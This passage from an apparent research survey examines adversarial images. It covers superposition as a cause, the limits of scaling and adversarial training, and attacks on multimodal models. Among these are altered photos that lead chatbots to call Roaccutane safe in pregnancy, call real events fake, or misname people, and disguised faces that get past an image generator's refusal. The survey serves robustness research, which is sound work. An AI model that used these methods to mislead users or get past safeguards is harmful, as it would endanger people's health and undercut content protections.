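The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, and the network ignores any reading below 0.3. If an ordinary image fully activates two of them, the interference is 0.2 and the network correctly ignores it. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.05 produces a reading of 0.5, so feature j seems to be present. As in the linear account, many small changes add up, but here they add up across features inside the network.

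Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks represent more features when each one occurs rarely, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced that number. Vulnerability dipped once, where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so their arrangement seems to matter as well as their number.

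*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. The researchers trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, so they could calculate whether an attack had changed the true answer. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave the classes directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlapped and attacks succeeded. These attacks closely matched the best attack calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. The share of attacks on one network that also worked on another ranged from 5%, when the data left the networks free to arrange their directions differently, to 98%, when it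 forced them into the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the final answer. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how attacks would affect the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the classifiers' resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. If overlap between the classes were the main cause, the wider networks should have been much harder to attack. Superposition in earlier layers might explain this, but the researchers measured it only in the last one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

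In ordinary networks, researchers do not know the true features and have to estimate them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. Gorton and Lewis found that these autoencoders made smaller errors on robust versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders to estimate the number of features instead. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity, their count is

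F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The feature count F is 10 when ten features are equally active and near 1 when one feature dominates. Adversarial training raised F by up to 100% on two-class tasks but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features, and F rose up to fourfold in the later layers of ResNet-18.

This contradicts the simple prediction that a network must lose features to become robust. It is weaker evidence against the idea that interference causes adversarial examples, because F does not measure how much the features overlap. For example, a robust network could have more features but arrange them in less harmful directions.

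*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, and adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 faint ones. This fits the idea that robust training discards fragile features, but the set-up made the result likely. The strong features were 30 times the size of the faint ones, and the attack could change a faint feature by several times its maximum value, so keeping the faint features could hardly have helped.

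The main question about capability is whether larger networks use their extra dimensions to separate features, which would reduce interference, or to store more of them, which would not. A better reasoner might also help, but not in every case. If three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, activating all three equally gives the same code as activating none, so no reasoner could distinguish the two. But attacks may leave traces. In Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18, a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. A reasoner with access to that activity could notice that something was wrong, even if it could not recover the right answer.

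The table compares the predictions of the five accounts, assuming that nobody trains the network on attacked images.

| Account | More parameters | More data of the same kind | Better reasoning over the same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | No help if the network stays nearly linear | No help | Helps only if the code holds more than the corrupted sum |
| Non-robust features | No help, and may add fragile features | No help, since the features really are predictive | Helps only if the code also holds robust features |
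| Law of robustness | Necessary for a smooth close fit, but not sufficient | Raises the number of parameters needed | No prediction |
| Computational hardness | No help with the usual training | No help, since data is not the obstacle | No prediction |
| Superposition | Helps if dimensions grow faster than features | Unclear | May detect an attack, but cannot separate identical codes |

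## Do larger models and more data make image recognition robust?

Larger models and more training data make image recognition more reliable when pictures are noisy, blurred or partly covered. On their own, they do almost nothing against changes calculated to fool a particular model. Adversarial training helps against such changes, especially when developers also enlarge the network and its training data, but the best networks still fail on many pictures altered in this way that people recognise.

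Enlarging an image recogniser replaces the faulty stage with a new one, so it is not correction in use. The question is whether the new stage has the same fault.

### Random damage and calculated damage

Researchers use the word "robustness" for two quite different measurements. Let f be a network, x a picture, y its correct label and δ a change to the pixels. Then

corruption accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y), where δ is random or fixed in advance,

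robust accuracy = P(f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ).

A network can score almost 100% on corruption accuracy and 0% on robust accuracy, because random changes tend to cancel out while calculated ones can add up. *RobustBench*, the standard public leaderboard, therefore treats common corruptions and optimised attacks as separate tasks. Nobody can try every allowed change δ, so the leaderboard runs AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods, and counts the pictures that the network still gets right, which may overstate its true robust accuracy.

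Not every study keeps the two apart. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test pictures in six ways:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent patterns of circles and similar shapes
- a more varied set of geometric patterns
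- objects cut out and pasted onto a plain or noisy background
- standard corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects
- paintings, sketches and embroidery in place of photographs.

The attack success rate was the share of pictures that a model first got right and then got wrong. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models usually have more training data too, so the team also fitted both together:

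attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters).

By this formula, ten times the data improves the rate by less than half a point. This may underestimate the effect of data, because the 36 models also differed in design, training method and image quality. Two of them had the same design and similarly selected data. The one trained on 2.5 billion images had an average rate of 24.3%, and the one trained on 400 million had 27.1%, a difference of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. One pair is not conclusive, but it is a better comparison than most of the others in the study.

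The formulas are also unreliable for models larger than those tested, which had at most about 3 billion parameters. The formula based on size alone predicts that failures would disappear at about 35 billion parameters, but the data give no reason to expect this.

None of the six tests used a change calculated against the model. Zimmerli and colleagues call the changes attacks, but they were random or fixed in advance, and the team leaves gradient-based attacks to future work. Their study is good evidence that scale helps with unusual or damaged pictures, but it provides no direct evidence about adversarial examples like the one in the Roaccutane photograph.

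In the detailed results, six models had average attack success rates between 18.5% and 27.1%, but the most opaque circle pattern alone fooled them 54% to 88% of the time. Even an attacker who could only choose from this ready-made list of attacks would do far better than the average suggests.

### The same models under both tests

The best model in that comparison was the largest version of DINOv2, an image encoder that learns from unlabelled photographs. It failed on only 10.3% of altered pictures, and larger versions of DINOv2 did better than smaller ones. All four versions were trained on the same 142 million images, so more data cannot explain the improvement.

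Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked three models from the same family, using full access to each network to calculate changes of at most 3/255 per pixel. Each model was given a photograph of an Oxford landmark and had to rank other photographs, placing those of the same landmark first. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is 100% when all the matching photographs are at the top.

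| | 21 million parameters | 86 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 84.5% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Attacked, no defence (the highest of three attacks) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary pictures, with dithering | 77.1% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Attacked by the strongest method, with dithering | 72.0% | 82.8% | 88.9% |

Without a defence, all three versions failed almost completely, regardless of size, even though larger models in the same family did better on the corruption test. Together, these results are the clearest evidence that resistance to random damage does not necessarily bring resistance to calculated damage.

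The defence in the lower rows is Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique. It rounds each pixel's colour channels, here to three levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels so that the average colour of a small area stays about right. The levels are about 127/255 apart, so a change of 3/255 mostly disappears or affects which way a pixel rounds, which breaks up the attacker's pattern.

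Dithering also damages the picture, which lowered the smallest version's score on ordinary pictures by 7.3 points but the largest version's by only 0.3. Belousov and colleagues suggest that larger models tolerate the speckling better, which fits the corruption results. If so, scale has made the encoder better at coping with a harsh filter that removes the attack, without making the encoder itself any harder to attack.

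The figures in the table come from attackers who did not know about the filter. The researchers also tried attackers who did, but they report that test only for the smallest version. With dithering followed by blurring, its accuracy at naming objects fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, but the attack may have been weak. Rounding gives an attacker no useful slope to follow, so the researchers calculated the slope as if the rounding were not there. When they dithered the picture at every step of this calculation, even a model with no defence still named 91.6% of the objects correctly, compared with 0.4% under the original attack. A better method might lower accuracy much more, and nobody knows whether the larger versions would keep their advantage against it.

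### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training is much more effective than scale alone, but it takes a lot of computation because every training step includes an attack on the network. Most research on how it scales uses CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels square, with an attack budget of 8/255.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on it with different sizes, training methods and amounts of computation. For the best network at each level of computation, they found

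robust accuracy = 50.86 × C^0.01,

where C is the computation used in training. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Taken literally, the formula requires about 5 million times the computation to go from 60% to 70%. But the exponent is rounded, and any value between 0.005 and 0.015 would fit the published figure, so the answer could be anything from about 30,000 times to more than 20 trillion.

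Other researchers had already reached 71% without any such increase, so the formula describes this set of training methods better than it describes what computation can achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million artificial training pictures, and their best network reached only 60.1%. When they followed another team's published recipe, they got 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%. They also found that robustness grew faster with computation when they used artificial pictures.

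Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pursued that lead. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures of varying realism, then fitted the error on attacked pictures as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, α and β are constants. Enlarging the network shrinks one term, and adding pictures shrinks another. E remains however large both become, though it is smaller when the artificial pictures are more realistic.

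According to the formula, earlier teams had made their networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures, then beat the previous method's 267-million-parameter network by about one percentage point with the same training computation. With more computation, the team reached a robust accuracy of 73.7%, a record at the time.

But it forecast that even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The team's large training runs used about 10^21 operations, so the forecast extrapolates by about nine orders of magnitude, and a small error in the fitted exponents would change the compute estimate enormously. The forecast also assumes that nobody finds a better training method.

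*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard had moved only slightly by July 2026. The table gives the leaderboard's most robust network for each image dataset, alongside the best accuracy of any network without adversarial training.

| | Robust accuracy | Same network, ordinary pictures | Best ordinary network, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
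| CIFAR-100, budget 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, budget 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

All three records use *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification made to networks after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it improved a network with the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one, so the latest gain there did not come from scale.

The last two columns show that robust networks are worse at ordinary recognition, partly because they often use older designs. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss in accuracy still ranged from 3.5 points on the easiest task to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. There is therefore some trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures, at least with current methods.

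The leaderboard has no network newer than 2024, and two later projects suggest that further scaling can still improve robustness on realistic photographs. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, using a larger network and more synthetic images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a widely used encoder that learns to match pictures with captions. Earlier teams had added brief adversarial training to a finished CLIP model, but this team used it from the start, on about a billion web images.

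At a budget of 4/255, their encoder classified 60.0% of attacked ImageNet pictures correctly, against 17% to 43% for the earlier robust versions and 0% for OpenAI's original. On unaltered pictures it did almost as well as the original, with 74.8% against 76.6%. The new encoder was also larger than the others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size, data and earlier adversarial training. But the original's zero again suggests that training on more ordinary data isn't enough to make a model robust, because the original had learned from 400 million captioned images and was accurate on ordinary photographs.

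### When the attack really changes the picture

Part of the remaining failure on CIFAR-10 comes from attacked pictures that people also misclassify. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network got 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test pictures wrong. Three members of the team classified those 2,629 pictures and got about 64% right on average, which was about 25% worse than they did on the unaltered versions.

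The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their label said. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. A change of 8/255 can apparently be enough to do that in a picture 32 pixels square.

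Marking a network wrong for calling a picture a deer makes no sense when people see a deer too. Without these invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people could also recognise every attacked picture that the network got right, their accuracy would be 90.5% on the full set and 96.5% on the valid pictures.

The 90.5% figure is very close to the ceiling the scaling formula predicts, which suggests that invalid pictures may be why the ceiling is below 100%. The agreement could also be luck, since one number comes from a very long extrapolation, the other comes from three colleagues, and an attack on a different network would have produced different invalid pictures.

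### Why one budget can mislead

A test at a fixed ε records only whether a picture survives changes of that size. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network get picture x wrong, with r(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. Then

robust accuracy at ε = share of pictures with r(x) > ε.

A leaderboard score therefore measures robustness at only one size of change. If one network fails at changes of about 1/255 and another at about 2/255, both score zero at 3/255, although fooling the second takes a change twice as large. This could have happened in the dithering study, where all three undefended encoders were already close to zero. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found large differences when changes were limited to 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, with one undefended network at 48.1% robust accuracy and another at 6.1%. So scale may bring some improvement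 that the usual tests miss. That improvement would matter little in practice if an attacker could overcome it with a slightly larger change that people still can't see.

Large budgets can also understate robustness, because invalid pictures count as failures. But a fixed budget can make a network look safer than it is. The usual rule limits the change to each pixel separately. Another common rule limits the total change to the picture, which allows large changes in a few places. A network that withstands attacks under one rule may fail under the other. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 points between such rules, averaged over ten models. Real attackers don't have to follow any of these rules. The Roaccutane photograph used four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and a person could still read the box.

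A better report would give the whole curve for several kinds of change and exclude each picture once people no longer agree with its label.

### Do larger models make more human mistakes?

Some of these results support the more optimistic view that models' mistakes become more like people's as the models grow. If that continued far enough, an attacker could fool a model only by changing a picture enough to fool people too.

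The evidence for this is strongest in networks that have had adversarial training. Elsayed and colleagues calculated their patterns from networks that mostly had not had it, and those patterns misled people only in a brief glimpse. By contrast, people may still misclassify Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive pictures even with extra time. Wang and colleagues built a vision-language model with their robust encoder, and attacks on it sometimes produced readable words in the picture without any instruction to do so. Apparently, faint patterns no longer worked, and the attack had to add something that a person could also notice.

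However, people still did not share most of the best CIFAR-10 network's errors. Of the 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong, 1,902, or 72%, were valid. Only about 280, or 11%, led most people to the same wrong answer. GPT-4 recognised 44% of the 2,629 and people recognised 64%, although the attack did not target GPT-4. GPT-4 was not tested on the unaltered versions, so it may have just been worse than people at reading tiny pictures.

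The evidence that scale alone makes image recognition robust is much weaker. On the geometric patterns, Zimmerli and colleagues found that six people stayed above 93% accuracy at every level of opacity, while ResNet50, a small older network, fell from 99.9% to 26.2%. A medium-sized DINOv2 came close to the people, which fits the view that scale helps. But ResNet50 came equally close after training on pictures with similar patterns, reaching 87.2% at the hardest level with no added parameters. That improvement carried over to new shapes but not to new colours, so the network had learned to ignore those particular patterns rather than to see as people do.

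The undefended encoders provide the most direct test of robustness to calculated changes, and they fail it. People have no trouble with a photograph of a landmark after a change of 3/255, but the 300-million-parameter encoder could no longer match it to other photographs of the same place. A fairer test of scale combined with adversarial training would train networks of several sizes with one method, attack each network separately, and measure what share of its failures people also make. If the optimists are right, that share should rise steadily with size.

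## Can newer models or longer reasoning see past a corrupted image?

When someone alters an image so that a model's vision encoder misrepresents it, longer reasoning rarely recovers what the picture shows, and newer models are not consistently harder to fool. Reasoning does help when the encoder's output still contains useful evidence, or when the model has another source of information that the alteration didn't affect.

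### Thinking on and thinking off

Many commercial models can answer with or without written reasoning, usually called thinking. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings on 1,000 photographs. They paired each photograph with an unrelated target picture and changed its pixels by at most 16/255, so that publicly available encoders would confuse it with the target. They then had commercial models describe the altered photographs. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o rated the similarity between the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and of the target above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

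| | Attack success, thinking off | Attack success, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 51.0% |

The team also ran three older attacks in both settings, for twelve comparisons in all. The largest difference was 3.8 percentage points, and the differences average zero. A success rate near 50% on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance alone could produce differences of this size.

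With a looser pass mark of 0.3, which also counts descriptions that share only part of the target's content, thinking lowered the success rate in all twelve comparisons, by about three percentage points on average. Thinking may therefore weaken some attacks a little. But with thinking on, the team's own attack still succeeded 73% to 93% of the time at this mark, and a description that fails to match the target may not match the original photograph either.

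Yuan and colleagues infer that the attack corrupts perception before reasoning begins, so that extra reasoning cannot recover the evidence. Their results fit this explanation, but asking the models to describe an image is not a hard test of it. Nothing in the context conflicted with what the models perceived, so they had little reason to doubt it. Turning thinking on also doesn't guarantee that a model thinks much, as Watanabe's illusion tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed.

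### Newer models under the same attack

Attacks improve along with models, so a fair comparison of two generations has to use the same attack on both. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that fooled GPT-4o 92.5% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 61% of the time, so GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool. An attack from 2025 fooled GPT-4o 68% of the time, and comparing that figure with the new attack's 61% on GPT-5.4 would hide most of the improvement.

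In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with a different attack, again using a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 pairs of pictures. The table gives the success rates from both studies, published in May and October. Rates are comparable only within a column.

| | May 2026 attack | October 2026 attack |
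|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 92.5%, GPT-5.4 60.8% | GPT-5.4 67.2%, GPT-5.5 69.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 61.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 81.3%, Gemini 3.1 70.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash 77.6%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.6 69.2%, Claude 4.7 76.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 82.2%, Claude Opus 5 75.6% |

The largest improvement is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. After that, the rates rise and fall without a clear trend. Jia and colleagues tested the newest of these models in August 2026, and the attack still succeeded against each more than half the time.

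Even the improvement in GPT-5.4 may not mean that its encoder is harder to fool. The researchers in both studies had no access to the commercial models' internals, so they calculated their changes to the images on public encoders and relied on the commercial ones responding similarly. A developer could lower the success rate just by using an encoder that resembles the public ones less. This probably explains part of the improvement, because a better attack succeeded much more often without any more access to the model. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the 2025 attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 only about 22% of the time, while their own succeeded 67% of the time.

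Size alone made almost no difference in the clearest comparison available. The May attack fooled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 86.0% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 85.9%. The October attack fooled them 82.1% and 82.3% of the time, respectively. One would expect this if most of the added parameters are in the language part of the model.

### An honest answer about the wrong picture

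Zhang and colleagues got ChatGPT to call Roaccutane safe in pregnancy by altering a photograph of the drug. They call their attack "AI authority laundering". The model follows its rules and answers honestly about what it has registered, and users trust the answer because they assume that the model sees the same picture they do. Training a model to be more honest or to refuse more harmful requests therefore does not address the problem.

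The team tested several models in two ways, using photographs in which no pixel value was changed by more than 8/255 of its full range. First, they altered photographs of eight well-documented events, including the moon landing and the September 11 attacks, to register as similar to the phrase "fake news", and asked each model five times whether the event was real. Second, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would register as each of the other nine, and asked who was in each of the 90 resulting images.

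| | Called a real event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Refuses to identify people | Refuses to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
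| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Refuses to identify people | Refuses to identify people |

The first column may overstate how often the models misperceived the event. Someone had altered these photographs, and ChatGPT explained one of its "fake" verdicts by saying that the image looked altered or synthetic. A model that noticed the alteration might have had a fairly good reason for its wrong verdict about the event.

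The identity results are harder to explain that way. They also show that hiding who is in a picture is much easier than making a model identify them as a specific other person. This matters for reasoning because a model that rejects the wrong name must still find the right one.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated picture of a woman next to a copy they had altered to register as a man. Claude described two people of different genders. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking also said the pictures showed different people. But when the researchers asked which picture had been manipulated, all the models chose the right one, pointing to its visible noise. They could detect the alteration but still did not match the altered copy to the original beside it.

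Information that one part of an AI system misses may still reach another part. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview refused every request to generate new images from photographs of ten public figures. When researchers altered the photographs to register as AI-generated faces, the model accepted 86 of 100 requests. From a sample of the resulting images, they estimate that most accurately depicted the real person. They suggest that the part of the system that decides whether to accept a request registered the wrong face, while the part that draws the image still received the right one. Nobody outside Google can check this directly, but the request named nobody, so the correct likeness could not have come from a name in the prompt.

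### Text as a second source

When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed against every model they tested, presumably because the models could still tell from the article's text what the photograph showed. To make the attack work, they had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text.

Even then, a person could read the words. One article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him, but five of the six models answered in every attempt that it was about Elon Musk. Only Llama 4 Maverick gave the actor's name, although it had been among the worst at recognising altered faces.

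A model can also check what an image appears to show against outside information. In one test, Grok received a headline about a billionaire's death, altered to register as a picture of Musk. When asked about the death, Grok rejected the story because it could find no other news of it. But when asked only who the picture showed, it had no claim to check and answered "Elon Musk".

Longer answers can also help the user notice a mistake. Grok wrongly warned that a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, was unsafe in pregnancy, but its explanation mentioned Roaccutane, so anyone who read that far could see it was describing a different drug. A one-sentence answer gave the same wrong warning without mentioning Roaccutane.

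### How much should a model trust its encoder?

A model that knows its encoder can be attacked should sometimes trust other evidence more. Suppose that the context makes it 95% likely that a box contains drug A and 5% likely that it contains drug B. The encoder then reads B. On ordinary pictures, it always reads B when the box contains B, and it reads B by mistake for one in 1,000 boxes of A. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B against A are

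(0.05 / 0.95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1,

so the probability of B is 98%. The reading outweighs the context, as it should if nobody has tampered with the picture.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has attacked the picture, and that an attack always makes the encoder read B. Let q be the chance of an attack and r the rate of mistakes on ordinary pictures. The chance of reading B when the box really contains A is

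q + (1 − q) × r = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101.

The reading now favours B by only 1 / 0.101, or about 9.9 to 1. The odds of B fall to (0.05 / 0.95) × 9.9, or about 0.52 to 1, and its probability falls to 34%. The model should now assign A the higher probability.

That conclusion depends on the context. If A and B had been equally likely beforehand, the probability of B would still be 91%. If the model were certain of an attack, the reading would provide no information, and the probability of B would return to 5%, its value before the model received the picture. Reasoning can stop the model from relying on a corrupted reading, but it doesn't recover the reading the encoder would have produced without the attack.

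An encoder that was better only on ordinary pictures would not help much either. However small r becomes, the reading can raise the odds of B by at most a factor of 1/q, which is 10 here. Even an encoder that made no mistakes on ordinary pictures would leave the probability of B at 34%.

Suspicion also lowers the model's confidence in genuine photographs of B, because it treats them the same way as attacked photographs of A. If attacks affected one picture in 10,000, the model should still put B at 98%. To justify more doubt, it would need some sign that this particular picture was suspect, such as the noise that models could point out when asked.

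The example also shows why image search is a poor check. Suppose a search engine is as accurate as the encoder on ordinary pictures, but the same attack always fools it too. A second reading of B then raises the probability only from 34.3% to 34.5%, because an attack would produce both readings. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of shared failure in practice when Google, Yandex and Bing all returned only generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy.

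### When the encoder is partly robust

The main evidence that reasoning can help comes from *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from a puzzling result in earlier work at OpenAI, where longer reasoning protected a model against many text attacks but did little against altered images. Image attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most reasoning tested.

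The team proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It predicts that extra computation at the time of use helps more when the components of the attacked data resemble the model's training data. A model with an adversarially trained encoder should therefore gain more from reasoning than one without.

The test used 200 pictures altered at 16/255 to fool models other than the ones tested. The three small models in the table chose from 30 possible answers and the two large ones from 1,000, so the small models' scores can't be compared with the large models' scores. Each cell gives accuracy without written reasoning, then with it.

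| | Adversarial training | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% | 31.5, 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Brief, encoder only | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% | 5.5, 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Extensive | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% | 0, −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% | 36.5, 41.0 |
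| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% | 44.0, 49.5 |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two adversarially trained models made statistically significant gains on the attacked pictures. This supports RICH less than it seems to, because FARE-LLaVA gained only 3 points more than LLaVA-1.5. That is six pictures out of 200, too few to show that reasoning helped it more.

The last column also suggests a more modest conclusion than theirs. Reasoning raised FARE-LLaVA's accuracy by 9.5 points on both ordinary and attacked pictures, so the attack lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points with or without reasoning. Reasoning made the model better at recognition in general but didn't repair the damage from the attack. In the three models without adversarial training, the damage grew because reasoning helped more on ordinary pictures than on attacked ones.

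A better test changed only the encoder. The team briefly trained the encoder of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, on adversarial images. They then made both the original model and the version with the trained encoder reason for fixed lengths, up to thousands of tokens, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Longer reasoning produced significant gains on attacked pictures only in the version with the trained encoder. In one example, a picture of a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in that version's reasoning. A snout came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which ended with the conclusion that there wasn't one and a wrong answer.

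However, the benefit of longer reasoning did not rise steadily with robustness. Some of the versions the team trained that did best on attacked pictures with almost no reasoning gained the least from more of it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the available improvement.

Another experiment completely separated the encoder from the reasoner. The three small models described the attacked pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the object from the descriptions alone. When the descriptions came from LLaVA-1.5, Claude did no better with more reasoning. LLaVA-1.5 described a picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" however long it reasoned. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, swimming, which was vague but gave Claude enough information to identify the bird with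 more reasoning. Claude chose "redshank", a wading bird, when it reasoned little, and correctly chose "American coot" when it reasoned more.

The researchers think adversarial training helps partly because it lets the model follow instructions even when an image is under attack. They also tested repeating an instruction to trust the text over the image. At a very large attack budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed to fool Delta2-LLaVA from 25 to 63, while the other two models never averaged as many as ten. But repeating an instruction is different from reasoning, and the recognition tests included no such instruction. A simpler explanation fits those tests just as well, namely that reasoning helps to the extent that the encoder passes on evidence.

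### Reasoning without words

Some newer models reason in lists of numbers instead of written words, a method called latent reasoning. This might seem better suited to images, since the model doesn't have to put everything it detects into words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, LVR, Monet and SkiLa, alongside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words and is the base for all three. The researchers had full access to each model and changed pixel values by at most 4/255 of their full range.

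They also replaced each model's reasoning about an altered picture with its reasoning about the original. The table gives accuracy on three sets of visual questions, V*, MMVP and MMStar, in that order.

| | Original picture | Altered picture | Altered picture, reasoning from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (written) | 42%, 73%, 56% | 8%, 9%, 18% | 25%, 40%, 52% |
| LVR (latent) | 72%, 71%, 62% | 0%, 1%, 11% | 0%, 5%, 13% |
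| Monet (latent) | 70%, 69%, 59% | 2%, 5%, 8% | 2%, 5%, 8% |
| SkiLa (latent) | 73%, 69%, 55% | 5%, 1%, 5% | 5%, 3%, 7% |

The attack defeated all four models, although Qwen kept slightly more of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to revise a wrong initial answer. Their attack may have favoured Qwen because it targeted each model's leading answer just before reasoning began. An attack on the final answer might have left a smaller gap between Qwen and the other models.

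The latent models' results are weak evidence about whether visual reasoning could resist an attack, because their latent steps hardly affected their answers. When the researchers replaced those steps with zeros, LVR still scored 72% on the original V* pictures, the same as before. The models' answers seem to have been mostly determined before the latent reasoning began, so even good reasoning would have had little chance to correct them.

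Qwen's written reasoning affected its answers, but its partial recovery does not show that reasoning can overcome a corrupted image, because the substituted text came from the original picture and supplied information that the altered one no longer provided. In the reverse substitution, when Qwen received an original picture with reasoning written about the altered one, its accuracy fell from 42% to 25% on V*, from 73% to 31% on MMVP and from 56% to 24% on MMStar. Written reasoning can therefore carry an encoder's mistake into a later answer even when the model is given an unaltered picture.

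## Do size and longer reasoning protect language models from adversarial text?

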